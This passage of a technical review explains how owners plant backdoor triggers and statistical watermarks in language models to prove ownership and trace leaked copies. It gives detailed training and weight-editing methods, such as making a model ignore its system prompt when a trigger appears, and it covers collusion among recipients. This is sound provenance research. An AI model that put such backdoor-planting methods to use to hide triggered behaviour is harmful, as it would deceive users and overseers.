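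Many schemes have no explicit λ, but the mix of training examples has the same effect. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to each batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. If a batch has 100 ordinary pictures, this is equivalent to a λ of 0.02. Despite this low weight, the model sees each trigger often. A pass through 50,000 ordinary pictures takes 500 batches, during which the model sees each ordinary picture once and each of the 100 triggers ten times. The researchers also tried four and eight triggers per batch and got the best results with two.

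### Instructional Fingerprinting

A language model doesn't choose its output from a short list of labels, so the owner has to invent a response as well as a trigger. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* began with triggers from earlier backdoor research, such as the rare token "cf". It was hard to train models to associate these with a response, and fine-tuning easily erased any association they learned. The researchers suspected that the triggers were too short. Because a few examples of instructions and answers can change a model's behaviour across many tasks, they wrote their triggers as instructions.

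Each trigger contains a "secret", a jumble of classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The simpler of two templates adds only the word "FINGERPRINT" after the secret. In the other, a user asks an assistant to decrypt the secret and adds a hint that it is a fingerprint message. The owner usually makes ten triggers and pairs them all with the same response, ハリネズミ (Japanese for "hedgehog").

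These ten pairs all have the same answer, so a model trained on them alone could fit them by answering "hedgehog" to every prompt. The training set therefore also includes five ordinary instructions, with normal answers, for each trigger. These regularisation samples are meant to keep the model from producing nonsense. The full set has only 60 examples, and training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on it took less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU).

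The owner also has to decide which tokens the loss should cover. Language models normally learn to predict every token in a text, which here would include the secret. But the secret is random, so learning to predict it changes the weights for no benefit. The method worked better when the loss covered only the response. The conversational template also helped, because it left the model less to learn. The loss started at around 1 with that template, a typical token probability of about 37%, whereas with the simple template it often started above 3, a probability below 5%.

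There is also a variant for owners who expect to see the suspect model's weights. The owner trains only the model's token embeddings, each a list of *d* numbers, and a small add-on called the F-Adapter, which changes each embedding *e* to

*e* + *eAB*,

where *A* is a matrix with *d* rows and *d*′ columns, and *B* has *d*′ rows and *d* columns. Choosing a small *d*′ keeps the add-on small. If *d* is 4,096, a single square matrix would have 16.8 million entries, but with a *d*′ of 16, *A* and *B* have 131,072 between them.

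The owner publishes the model with its altered embeddings and keeps the adapter private. To test a suspect model, the owner takes its embeddings, applies the adapter, combines the result with the rest of the original model, and checks whether the combined model outputs "hedgehog". The test uses only the suspect model's embeddings, which helps explain why the variant survives fine-tuning so well in the paper's experiments. It also means that an owner with only API access cannot expect the same results.

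### Chain & Hash

*Instructional Fingerprinting* lets the owner choose the response, whereas *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) uses a cryptographic hash function to select it. Such a function turns any text into a fixed-length number. The same text always gives the same number, but even the slightest change gives an unrelated one, and there is no known practical way to find a text that produces a desired number.

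The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a set of questions, *Q*, and a list of 256 short responses, *R*, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question *q*, join together the question, the whole set *Q* and the whole list *R*, and compute the hash of the result.
3. Divide the hash by 256 and keep the remainder, a number from 0 to 255, which gives the position of the response in the list.
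4. Train the model to give each question its assigned response.

If the remainder for the third question is 47, its answer is response number 47. The hash for the third question covers the whole set of questions, so moving a comma in the eighth question changes that hash and almost certainly gives the third question a new response. The owner therefore cannot choose a convenient answer to one question without redrawing the answers to all the others, which helps them convince someone else that a match is genuine.

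The questions can be strings of ten random tokens or natural but unusual questions written by the models themselves. Random strings are easier for a model to memorise, while natural questions are harder for a host to filter out.

The mark has to work even if a host's hidden instructions tell the model to talk like a pirate or begin every reply with "ANSWER:". ProFLingo searches for a prompt that works under two templates. Russinovich and colleagues can change the model, so they train it to ignore the instructions when a trigger is present. They had GPT-4 write many different system prompts and trained the model to give the same response under each. They also put two to five random tokens before and after the question, so that the model would learn to answer the question and ignore the surrounding text. For base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, they used the prompt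 templates of several model families, because a future host might fine-tune the model with any of them.

The remaining training examples preserve the model's normal behaviour. Some are unrelated questions and others are near misses. If a trigger asks about Jupiter's atmosphere, for instance, the training set may also include a question about Jupiter's weather. For these examples, the aim is to answer as the original model would. The combined loss is

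*L* = *L*_fp + λ*L*_KL,

where *L*_fp is the loss on the triggers. *L*_KL is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. It compares the marked model's probabilities with the original model's for the five likeliest tokens at each step of the answer. This λ multiplies the term that protects normal behaviour, so raising it weakens the mark, the opposite of its effect in the earlier formula. The researchers set it to 1.

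In this method, training continues until the model gives every assigned response with a probability of at least 90%, rather than for a fixed number of passes, so its duration is hard to predict. Three runs with random questions on the same 8-billion-parameter chat model took 523, 611 and 71 minutes on eight GPUs.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it ten questions and checks whether each reply begins with the assigned response. The owner can claim ownership if at least two replies match.

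### Scalable Fingerprinting

Ten triggers may be too few, because a host can block any trigger the owner has revealed in a dispute, and an owner who gives copies to several companies may want different triggers in each. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to fit as many triggers as possible into one model.

Natural questions are useful as triggers because a host cannot easily filter them out, but earlier methods paired them with random responses, and training a model on a thousand such pairs noticeably harmed its general performance. If a model gives "German" a probability near 1 when asked for the official language of Germany, training must change it a good deal before it will answer "teapot". Random strings did less damage, presumably because a model seldom needs to respond sensibly to them, but a host would notice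 them.

Perinucleus sampling, named after the region of a cell just outside the nucleus, chooses a response that the original model could plausibly give but rarely would. It ranks all possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the nucleus, which is the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *t*. It then picks the response at random from the *k* tokens ranked just below the nucleus. In the main experiments, *t* is 0.8 and *k* is 3.

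The invented probabilities below show how this might work for a question about the official language of Germany.

| Next token | Probability | Running total | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74% | 74% | Nucleus |
| The | 15% | 89% | Nucleus |
| Deutsch | 3% | 92% | Candidate |
| Standard | 2% | 94% | Candidate |
| High | 1% | 95% | Candidate |
| All others | 5% | 100% | Excluded |

The most likely token has a probability below 80%, so the nucleus also includes the second most likely. The owner then picks one of the next three most likely tokens at random, for example "Deutsch". A response chosen this way has a probability of at most 20% in the original model, and the average in the experiments was 1.4%. If the owner wants a longer response, the model continues from the chosen token.

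A larger *k* makes each answer harder to guess, but it also brings in stranger answers, which are harder to train in without damaging the model. With a *k* of 3, anyone who knew the question, the method and the original model would have a one-in-three chance of guessing the response. A single match therefore proves much less than in Chain & Hash, so the owner has to ask many questions.

For training, Nasery and colleagues add up the loss over all the pairs and use two methods to limit the side effects. The first pulls the weights back towards their original values after every step:

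new weights = (1 − λ) × (weights after the step) + λ × (original weights).

The researchers set λ, the share of the original value in each average, to 0.75. Suppose a weight starts at 1.000 and each training step raises it by 0.040. The first step takes it to 1.040, and averaging brings it back to 1.010. The second step takes it to 1.050, which averaging reduces to 1.0125. However many steps follow, the weight after averaging never exceeds about 1.0133. The model therefore has to learn the triggers through many small changes that keep its weights close to their original values.

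The second method mixes in text that the original model generated, so that training on the triggers does not change how the model normally writes. This text makes up a quarter of the data.

Using these methods, they put 24,576 triggers into Llama 3.1 8B, each a 16-token question with a one-token answer.

### Editing a few weights

The schemes above adjust weights gradually over repeated passes through a set of examples. Model editing gets a similar result with less computation by calculating a change to a small number of weights. Researchers developed it to correct individual facts in a model, such as the name of a new prime minister.

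*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses short phrases such as "INITIAL RELEASE" as triggers and pairs each with a target that the unedited model is unlikely to give. One illustrative pair is "MODEL OWNER" and "MICROSOFT". The method relies on a finding that feed-forward layers work rather like a lookup table. A matrix *W* in the layer turns a key vector *k* into a value vector *v* = *Wk*, and these associations store facts that the model has learned.

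The owner runs the trigger through the model and records the key it produces, *k*_t. The owner then searches for a value, *v*_t, that would make the model give the target answer. What remains is to find a change to the matrix, Δ, that turns the key into this value. *FPEdit* finds the Δ that minimises

‖(*W* + Δ)*k*_t − *v*_t‖² + ‖Δ‖² + ‖Δ*K*_p‖².

The double bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. The first term is small when the trigger produces the right value, the second when the change is small, and the third when the change does not affect *K*_p, the keys of triggers already added. Δ may also only act in directions that have no effect on keys from ordinary text. The owner estimates those keys from a large sample, and earlier work on editing typically used 100,000 pieces of text from Wikipedia.

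A matrix with one row shows why this restriction matters. Let *W* be (2, 1), and suppose ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) and the trigger produces (1, 1). Multiplying *W* by each key gives 2 for ordinary text and 3 for the trigger. The owner needs the trigger to give 7. The smallest change that does this is adding (2, 2) to *W*, but then ordinary text gives 4 instead of 2. Adding (0, 4) also raises the trigger's value to 7, and ordinary text still gives 2. *FPEdit* looks for changes of this second type, although its penalty on the size of Δ means that it may stop short of the exact target. The protection is weaker for kinds of text that the sample does not include.

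The minimum has an exact formula, so the owner can calculate the change in a single step. Wang and colleagues edited five of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and added ten triggers in less than two minutes.

A second editing method, *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), stores the mark in facts about novels that do not exist. The owner prepares lists of 256 invented authors, 256 titles and 256 protagonists. A hash of the owner's identity supplies three numbers from 0 to 255, which select one entry from each list. This allows 256³, or about 16.8 million, combinations.

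In one example, the original model is asked for the protagonist of Caleb Thornfield's novel *The Golden Legacy* and makes up the name Elias Thornfield. The owner edits the model until it answers "Valen Aurelius", the name the hash selected. Including rephrased versions of the question in the edit helps it work when the wording changes. Including questions about Thornfield's other novels, or about a book of the same title by someone else, helps keep the new name from appearing where it shouldn't.

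Wu and colleagues call the method "training-free", but only in the sense that it has no fine-tuning run. As in *FPEdit*, the owner still runs an optimisation to find the internal values that produce the desired answer, though this took a tenth of the time that full fine-tuning did.

### A trigger spread over two messages

In all these schemes the model learns a fixed list of triggers, or in *EditMF* a fixed fact. *CTCC* (2025) proposed teaching it a rule instead. The model gives its secret response when a user's latest message contradicts an earlier one. For example, a user first says "I don't like drinking water" and then "I drank three bottles of water today", neither of which is suspicious by itself.

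The training set has 2,000 conversations of three types. In 500 of them, the user contradicts an earlier message, and the model learns to give the secret response. In another 500, the user starts the same way but stays consistent, and the model learns to reply normally. Without these, the model might learn to give the secret response to any mention of disliking water. The other 1,000 are ordinary conversations on subjects such as customer support. The researchers train a small add-on to the weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much like the F-Adapter, LoRA uses pairs of narrow matrices, but here they are added throughout the model. Training takes about an hour on one GPU.

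The researchers tested marked versions of three models on 95 contradictions, 47 of them new to the models, to check that they had learned the rule and not just the examples. All three gave the secret response every time. An owner can therefore write new triggers after release, without changing the model, whenever old ones become known. But real users sometimes contradict themselves, and the more generally a model has learned the rule, the more likely they are to trigger the secret response by accident.

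### A statistical bias in French

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, train the model to favour certain words whenever it writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language, rather than to give a secret response. In their main example the language is French, so any French question can serve as a test. Each answer looks normal, but over many answers the favoured words appear more often than expected.

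The bias comes from a type of text watermark called Red-Green. Before each new token, a secret key and the preceding few tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next. The watermark then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, which multiplies their odds by *e*^δ. If green tokens have a combined probability of 25% and δ is 1, the boost raises it to 48%. If a red token has a 99% probability, though, the boost raises the green tokens only from 1% to 2.7%. The method therefore needs subjects where several next words are plausible, unlike multiplication tables.

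Gloaguen and colleagues train the bias into the weights because a host could leave out a boost that software adds during generation. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. At each position in a French text, they boost the green tokens in the teacher's probabilities and train the new model to match the result. The training loss for French is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the boosted probabilities and the new model's probabilities.

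For non-French text, the new model should match the teacher without any boost. The loss adds up every increase in a token's probability relative to the teacher and ignores the decreases. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss is 0.10. Since probabilities add up to 1, the loss is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The total loss is again a weighted sum, *L*_watermark + λ*L*_reg, where *L*_reg is the loss for non-French text.

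To test a suspect model, the owner sends it many French questions, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green, which is also the share of green tokens to expect from an unmarked model. If *n* is the number of tokens counted and *g* is the share of them that are green, the test statistic is

*Z* = (*g* − γ) / (β √(γ(1 − γ) / *n*)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is how much the share would typically vary by chance, with a correction, β, which the example below sets to 1. For an unmarked model and a long enough text, *Z* follows the standard normal distribution, so the owner can look up how often chance alone would produce a given *Z* or higher. An owner who accepts a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would require a *Z* above about 4.26.

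In the following invented example, γ is 25%. The first two rows are for an unaltered copy whose answers are 31% green. The third is for a copy that the host has altered enough to lower that share to 26%.

| Answers | Tokens counted | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 62 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 500 | 620 | 6.20 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | 10.33 |

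In the first row, the chance variation is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or 3.06 percentage points. The surplus is 6 points, so *Z* is 1.96. An unmarked model would do as well about once in 40 attempts, which is far too often to support an accusation. Ten answers with the same surplus increase *Z* by a factor of √10, to 6.20, which would happen by chance only about three times in ten billion.

The third row shows how the method can still detect a weakened mark. A surplus of one percentage point is too small to notice in a single answer but unmistakable over 1,000 answers. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions and limited each answer to 200 tokens. The real count is somewhat smaller than in the table because they remove duplicates, so that a phrase the model keeps repeating doesn't count as new evidence each time.

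If a host damages the model's learned response to an exact trigger, the owner may be unable to detect the watermark. With a statistical bias, the owner can compensate for a good deal of damage by asking the model more questions. However, the bias slightly distorts the model's French for every user, while an exact trigger affects only users who happen to type it.

### When the owner has to act

Adi and colleagues trained some classifiers with the trigger images included from the start, and added the triggers to others by continuing the training of a finished model. Both kinds learned the labels of all 100 trigger images, but the classifiers trained with the triggers from the start generally kept those labels better when someone later retrained the model.

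All the language-model schemes described here start from a model that has finished its original training. *Instructional Fingerprinting*, Chain & Hash, Scalable Fingerprinting, *CTCC* and the French watermark each add a short round of fine-tuning, while *FPEdit* and *EditMF* edit the finished weights. This is far more practical than including the triggers in the original training of a large model, which may take months and which the owner would have to repeat to change the mark. The owner can wait until shortly before release to decide on a mark, but must add it before the model is released.

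Because this training comes last and takes fairly little compute, the owner can repeat it for each recipient. Nasery and colleagues suggest giving every company that receives the weights a copy with its own triggers. If Mistral had done this with its early-access model, it could have traced the leaked file to a customer. A developer who distributes only a LoRA add-on for someone else's model can mark the add-on too. Russinovich and colleagues did this by applying Chain & Hash to the add-on alone.

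## What must the owner have, do and keep secret?

The owner must do most of the work on a backdoor watermark before releasing the model, without knowing whether anyone will copy it, but can leave most of the work on a post-release fingerprint until later.

| Stage | Post-release fingerprint | Backdoor watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Keep an exact copy of the finished weights. | Decide to mark the model, choose secret triggers and responses, run the training or editing, and test the marked model again. |
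| At release | Nothing further. | Release only marked copies. If the copies differ, record who received which. |
| During an investigation | Search for queries using the weights and gradients of the owner's model, try them on independent models, then query the suspect. With white-box access, compare weights instead. | Send the suspect some of the stored triggers and count the expected responses. |
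| After the first public test | Assume that hosts know the queries, and search for new ones. | Assume that hosts know the triggers, and use others from the stored set. The owner cannot add any to copies already released. |

It is hard to tell how many developers plan this far ahead. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found no mention of watermarks or any other technique for tracing a model's origin in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers note that a developer may use a technique without reporting it, and an owner with a secret mark has some reason to keep quiet. Mistral's chief executive mentioned the watermark in miqu only after the model had leaked.

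### Computing time

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, has the best comparison of running times for post-release fingerprints. They timed eight methods on four models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using two RTX 4090 graphics cards. The four white-box methods took between 44 and 110 seconds. Of the three black-box methods that compare ordinary answers, two took less than 80 seconds and the third took 1,113. TRAP, the only targeted fingerprint tested, took 10,999 seconds, or just over three hours.

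These are total times for the whole set of models, and TRAP's includes both the GCG search for its suffixes and the queries. Shao and colleagues cut that search to 100 rounds, which they found sufficient, while TRAP used 1,500. If the search accounts for nearly all of the three hours, running 1,500 rounds would take close to two days on the same cards. The times do not include obtaining the suspect model's weights, which is usually the hard part of a white-box test.

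Once the owner has those weights, the calculation can be simple. One of the fastest methods in the benchmark, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), involves little more than loading the two models' files and computing the standard deviation of certain weight matrices in each layer. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also takes its fingerprint from the stored weights, so the owner never has to run the model or choose prompts. Liu and colleagues caution that such methods may require a lot of computation for extremely large models. The methods can also need adapting as model designs change. The original HuRef does not work on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, in which several attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) share some of their matrices, so Shao and colleagues had to duplicate the shared matrices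 before testing it.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports how long a black-box fingerprint takes to prepare and to use. Optimising each prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 0.2 hours on one RTX 6000 card, so the standard set of 300 prompts took 60 hours. The prompts can be optimised in parallel, so an owner with 60 cards could finish in about an hour. Testing a suspect model took 14 seconds in the easier "gray-box" setting, where the owner sees more than the finished text. With text alone, the owner had to send each prompt 100 times, or 30,000 queries in total, which took 28 minutes on the researchers' own hardware. An owner testing a commercial service would have to pay for those queries.

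Most backdoor watermarks take less time to prepare than this. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports a run of under a minute, compared with 280 minutes for an earlier method, largely because the new method trained on 60 examples instead of about 14,000. Editing is not always faster than a short fine-tuning run. In *From Construction to Injection* (2025), two versions of an editing method took 2.9 and 3.8 minutes to put ten triggers into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, while fine-tuning with LoRA took 3.1 minutes and needed less memory.

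Training a statistical bias into a model costs more than training in a list of triggers, but both cost little. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the cost of renting hardware for their own watermark and two fingerprinting methods. Instructional Fingerprinting processed about 0.7 million tokens and Scalable Fingerprinting about 7 million, and both cost less than a dollar. The watermark processed 82 million tokens and cost about six dollars.

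Shao and colleagues write that fingerprinting often takes less computation than the fine-tuning required for a watermark. Their timings support this for methods that compare weights or ordinary answers, but targeted fingerprints usually take more computation than watermarks. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for both kinds from one set of experiments. Instructional Fingerprinting, a watermark despite its name, took 21 seconds to insert and 19 to verify, while TRAP, a targeted fingerprint, took 3,391 seconds in all. Chain & Hash is an exception among the watermarks, since the three runs its designers timed come to between 9 and 81 processor-hours, comparable to the 60 hours for 300 optimised prompts.

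### Checks on the marked model and on other models

The embedding times exclude a good deal of work. To develop Scalable Fingerprinting, Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 triggers into the model repeatedly, trying training step sizes across a 1,000-fold range and adjusting the two settings that protect normal behaviour. They picked the combination that did best on a shortened set of standard tests, then measured the result on a fuller set. Gloaguen and colleagues needed about four hours on one machine to train and evaluate each model.

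A company preparing a major release would have more to recheck after adding a backdoor watermark. The public will use the marked model, so any quality or safety tests the company ran on the unmarked model no longer describe exactly what it is releasing. The company could repeat all the tests or accept a shorter set of checks. A post-release fingerprint requires no rechecking because it leaves the model unchanged.

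The owner of a fingerprint instead needs to check how independent models respond to the queries, using other developers' models that preferably resemble the suspect in size, age and training. The models in LeaFBench descend from only seven originals, so even a benchmark of that size contains few independent cases. The owner of a watermark should run the same check, but also has an ideal control in the unmarked version of the model. If the marked version gives the planted response to a trigger and the unmarked version does not, the owner knows that the watermark training caused the difference.

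### Secrets that wear out

For a targeted fingerprint, the owner keeps the queries and recorded answers secret until the test. For most backdoor watermarks, the owner needs to keep only the list of triggers secret, not the response. *Instructional Fingerprinting*, for example, treats the response "hedgehog" as public and only the strings that produce it as private.

SEAL, the watermark that Dai and colleagues propose, requires the owner to keep more secrets, although the method itself can be public. It ties the model's internal representations of facts it already knows, such as Paris being the capital of France, to secret vectors that each stand for a 0 or a 1. For a 64-bit mark, the owner has to store 64 facts and 128 vectors. To test a hosted service, the owner must also prepare a secret set of tokens and reference prompts before deployment.

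An owner who compares weights has little to keep secret, because anyone who has both models can repeat the calculation, and the test still works after the result is published. An owner who tests with queries, however, normally has to show them to convince anyone else, and every host can then block those exact strings. Even if the owner publishes nothing, the queries pass through the suspect's servers, where the host can record them. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume, in the worst case, that a trigger is useless after one test.

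On that assumption, an owner who uses all ten triggers in each test can run the test once. Scalable Fingerprinting gives the owner many more triggers but uses them up faster, because an independent model may match any one of them with a probability of up to one in three. Nasery and colleagues derive a bound on how often such matches would mislead the owner. If the owner accepts a one-in-1,000 risk of being misled and the suspect still gives every secret answer, eight triggers are enough. If fine-tuning has reduced the rate of secret answers to 60%, the owner needs about 50, so a stock of 8,192 would last for about 160 tests. The bound is cautious, since most unmarked models in the researchers' tests gave the secret answer far less than a third of the time.

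Once the triggers run out, the owner has none left for the copies already released. The *CTCC* and French watermarks are partial exceptions. Their owners can keep writing new queries, but they have to keep the general rule behind those queries secret, because a host that learned it could look for every query of that kind.

Replacing a fingerprint requires only computing time. After exposing a TRAP query, the owner picks another number, searches for another suffix and tests it on independent models. The owner can repeat this as often as necessary and can prepare a separate set of queries for each suspect. The new queries still have to get past any filter the host has built, and a filter that rejects gibberish in general will block a new gibberish suffix as readily as the old one.

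### Telling one recipient from another

Suppose a developer gives the same model to 50 companies and a copy appears on a public website. All 50 copies have identical weights, so the developer would compute the same fingerprint from any of them. The developer can use that fingerprint to show that the public copy came from this model, but not to identify the company responsible.

Dai and colleagues also object that a fingerprint cannot distinguish a legitimate deployment from a stolen copy. This is true of the test itself, but the owner can often settle the question by checking its customer list for the host. This is harder if an unlisted host says it bought access from a listed customer, because the owner would then need to know which copy the host is running.

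The owner can trace a leak to a particular copy by giving each company a copy with its own triggers. If the public copy responds to the triggers from copy 17, the owner can start by questioning company 17, though someone may have stolen the model from that company. Each copy needs its own embedding run and some checking. For 50 companies, the runs are manageable at a few minutes each, but checking 50 slightly different models thoroughly would take far more work.

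Owners who rely on post-release fingerprints have no equivalent way to identify which company leaked a copy. They could compare the leaked copy with each company's fine-tuned version, but companies have little reason to hand those versions over.

### Recipients who pool their copies

Separate marks create a new weakness, because two dishonest recipients can compare their copies. If each trigger is in only one copy, the two models will respond to it differently. Without knowing the triggers, the recipients can send each incoming query to both models and refuse to answer whenever the outputs differ.

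In Nasery and colleagues' defence, the owner prepares *M* triggers and includes each one in each copy with probability *p*, so copies share triggers at random. To trace a suspicious service, the owner sends it all *M* triggers. Each time the service gives a secret response, every recipient whose copy contains that trigger gets one point. The owner accuses the recipient with the highest score. The owner can prepare each copy separately, without knowing how many recipients there will be.

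When a single recipient is dishonest, that recipient's copy scores about *Mp*, because it contains about *Mp* of the triggers and responds to all of them. Any other copy contains each of those triggers only with probability *p*, so its expected score is *Mp*².

The defence against a group of recipients depends on the assumption that the group must give an answer when all its models agree on it. If all the models contain the same trigger, they all give the same secret response, and the group can't tell from comparing them that it is being tested. A group of *K* recipients therefore reveals about *Mp*ᴷ triggers, each of which adds a point to every member's score.

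Suppose the owner has 1,600 triggers and includes each one in any given copy with a probability of one quarter, and the group refuses to answer whenever its models disagree.

| Copies pooled | Triggers in all of them (score of each member) | Average score of an innocent recipient | Chance that a particular innocent recipient ties with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | Practically zero |
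| 2 | 100 | 25 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 25 | 6 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 in 4,096 |

The final column is the chance that an innocent recipient's copy happens to contain every revealed trigger. For three pooled copies this is (1/4)^25, so the owner can still identify a member of the group with confidence. With four copies only about six triggers remain, and if there are 1,000 innocent recipients, the chance that at least one of their copies contains all of them is about 22%. The owner would then need more triggers or a higher *p*.

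Instead of refusing to answer, the group could give the answer that most of its models produce, or the one that the fewest produce. Both strategies would reveal more in a group of three. A majority vote reveals triggers that two of the three copies contain, and a minority vote reveals triggers that only one contains.

In the most effective strategy in the analysis, the group deliberately gives extra secret responses to triggers that only one member's copy contains, spreading these triggers evenly among the members. Suppose the group of three in the example adds ten for each member. Each member's score rises from 25 to 35, but the owner now sees 55 secret responses instead of 25, and the average innocent score rises from about 6 to 14. Innocent scores also vary more by chance, so the gap between a member and the average innocent recipient shrinks from 8.7 standard deviations to 6.6. The owner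 would still almost certainly accuse a member in this case.

Against this strategy, Nasery and colleagues prove that the owner will identify at least one member with probability 1 − δ or higher if the number of triggers is of the order of

*M* ≈ 2ᴷ *K*ᴷ⁺¹ log(*N*/δ),

where *N* is the number of recipients and *K* is now the largest group the owner wants to be able to trace. The number of recipients matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. The size of the group matters a great deal. Ignoring the logarithm, the expression is 32 for two members, 648 for three and 16,384 for four. It also guarantees only one culprit. A group could arrange for the evidence to point mainly to one member and leave the others hidden.

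The proof calls for more triggers than seem necessary in practice. For 2,048 recipients, groups of three colluders and a 1% risk of failure, its constants give about 33,500 triggers, with one in six of them in each copy. In the researchers' simulations with the same numbers of recipients and colluders, the owner nearly always succeeded with somewhat more than 2,048 triggers and a *p* of 0.243, or about 500 triggers per copy. That is still far more than the ten triggers in many schemes, which is why Nasery and colleagues consider a large capacity essential for security.

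Nasery and colleagues do not expect large groups to be a practical problem, because a group of *K* has to run *K* models for every query, at *K* times the cost. But this holds only if the members keep their models separate, and they could instead average the weights of their copies and run the result as one model at the ordinary cost. The proof does not cover averaging, since an averaged model may fail to give a secret response that all the originals would have given, or may give one that only some of them contained. Nasery and colleagues also leave combinations of pooling and fine-tuning to later work.

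*BlackCATT* (2026) studies averaging in federated learning, where several participants train a model together and each receives copies along the way. Putting different marks in the copies was not enough to trace participants who averaged them. The proposed remedy simulates random groups of participants during training, averages their copies and trains the marks to survive the averaging. It still mostly worked when colluders instead built a model from randomly chosen layers of their copies. A participant could still leak a copy from an earlier round, which would be a worse model but less well protected.

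*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) considers the same attack on models that route each token through a few of their many specialised parts. Each licensee's copy carries its own codeword, built from a bank of small add-ons to the weights. A larger bank let the owner trace larger groups, so the owner should enlarge the bank as the number of licensees grows.

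All these schemes identify colluders after an attack. For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes preventing the attack instead, by preparing the copies so that any model made by combining them is unusable.

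## What does each method change in the released model?

A post-release fingerprint does not change the weights, so the model's next-word probabilities stay the same for every prompt. RoFL involves some fine-tuning, but only of the owner's private copies. The owner could confirm that the released model is unchanged without running a benchmark, by checking that its file is identical before and after fingerprinting.

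Post-release fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, so the owner has to rely on peculiarities the model already has. Mistral retrained miqu from Llama 2, for example, so a fingerprint of miqu might also have matched other descendants of Llama 2. Searching longer for better queries helps only up to a point, because the strongest queries start to work on independent models too. *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) grants that fingerprinting doesn't alter the model, but objects that it cannot always tell models apart, especially when someone has tampered with them.

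A backdoor watermark avoids this limitation by changing the model. The question is how much the change costs.

### Scores before and after

Since the first schemes for image classifiers, researchers have claimed that backdoor watermarks have almost no effect on a model's performance. In 2018, Adi and colleagues found that training a classifier on their 100 trigger images changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than half a percentage point, and sometimes improved it. The results for language models are more mixed.

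*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports scores on about two dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. In early versions of its ten-trigger watermark, which used the simpler template, training all the weights often lowered scores severely, and training only the token embeddings lowered them even more. With the conversational template and a loss covering only the response, average scores instead rose slightly on all four models tested, whether the prompt included zero, one or five worked examples.

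The table gives the averages without worked examples and the averages for the French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues, who used eight benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

| Watermark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers | Llama 2 7B | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Ten triggers | Llama 2 13B | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Ten triggers | Mistral 7B | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Ten triggers | Amber 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 |
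| French text | Llama 3.2 1B | 42 | 42 |
| French text | Qwen2.5 3B | 58 | 58 |
| French text | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 62 |

There is no obvious reason a watermark would make a model more capable. The ten-trigger paper suggests that the gain came from the 50 ordinary instructions mixed into the training set, which may have made the models better at following instructions. If so, the comparison combines the effects of the triggers and the ordinary examples, and the triggers could have slightly reduced performance while the ordinary examples raised it by more. Training a control model on the 50 ordinary examples alone would separate the two effects.

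The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual tests. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B fell from 49.7% to 43.3% on MultiRC, a reading test, and the other three models fell by 1 to 3 points. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, Llama 2 7B rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. WSC has only 104 questions, so the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers, but it accounts for a third of the gain in the model's average because every test counts equally.

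The white-box variant with the private F-Adapter affected performance less. On both Llama 2 models, every score was the same to two decimal places before and after fingerprinting.

### The price of a distinctive answer

Nasery and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how a watermark reduces a model's performance, because they trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 triggers each. All the triggers were natural English text. The response was either a random token or a plausible but unlikely one chosen by Perinucleus sampling. They trained the model on each type of response with and without their two safeguards for its normal behaviour. The scores are averages over six standard tests.

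| Response | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus token | 58.0 | 61.1 |

With the safeguards on, a random response lowered the score by 5.3 points more than a plausible one did. The random response is more distinctive, though, because another model is much less likely to match a random token by accident. Scores stayed roughly level as the owner chose less likely responses, then dropped sharply once the nucleus covered more than 90% of the probability.

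The choice of trigger also affects how much damage is done. When the responses were random, strings of random words did the least damage, followed by natural English. Text that was odd but still recognisable as language did the most.

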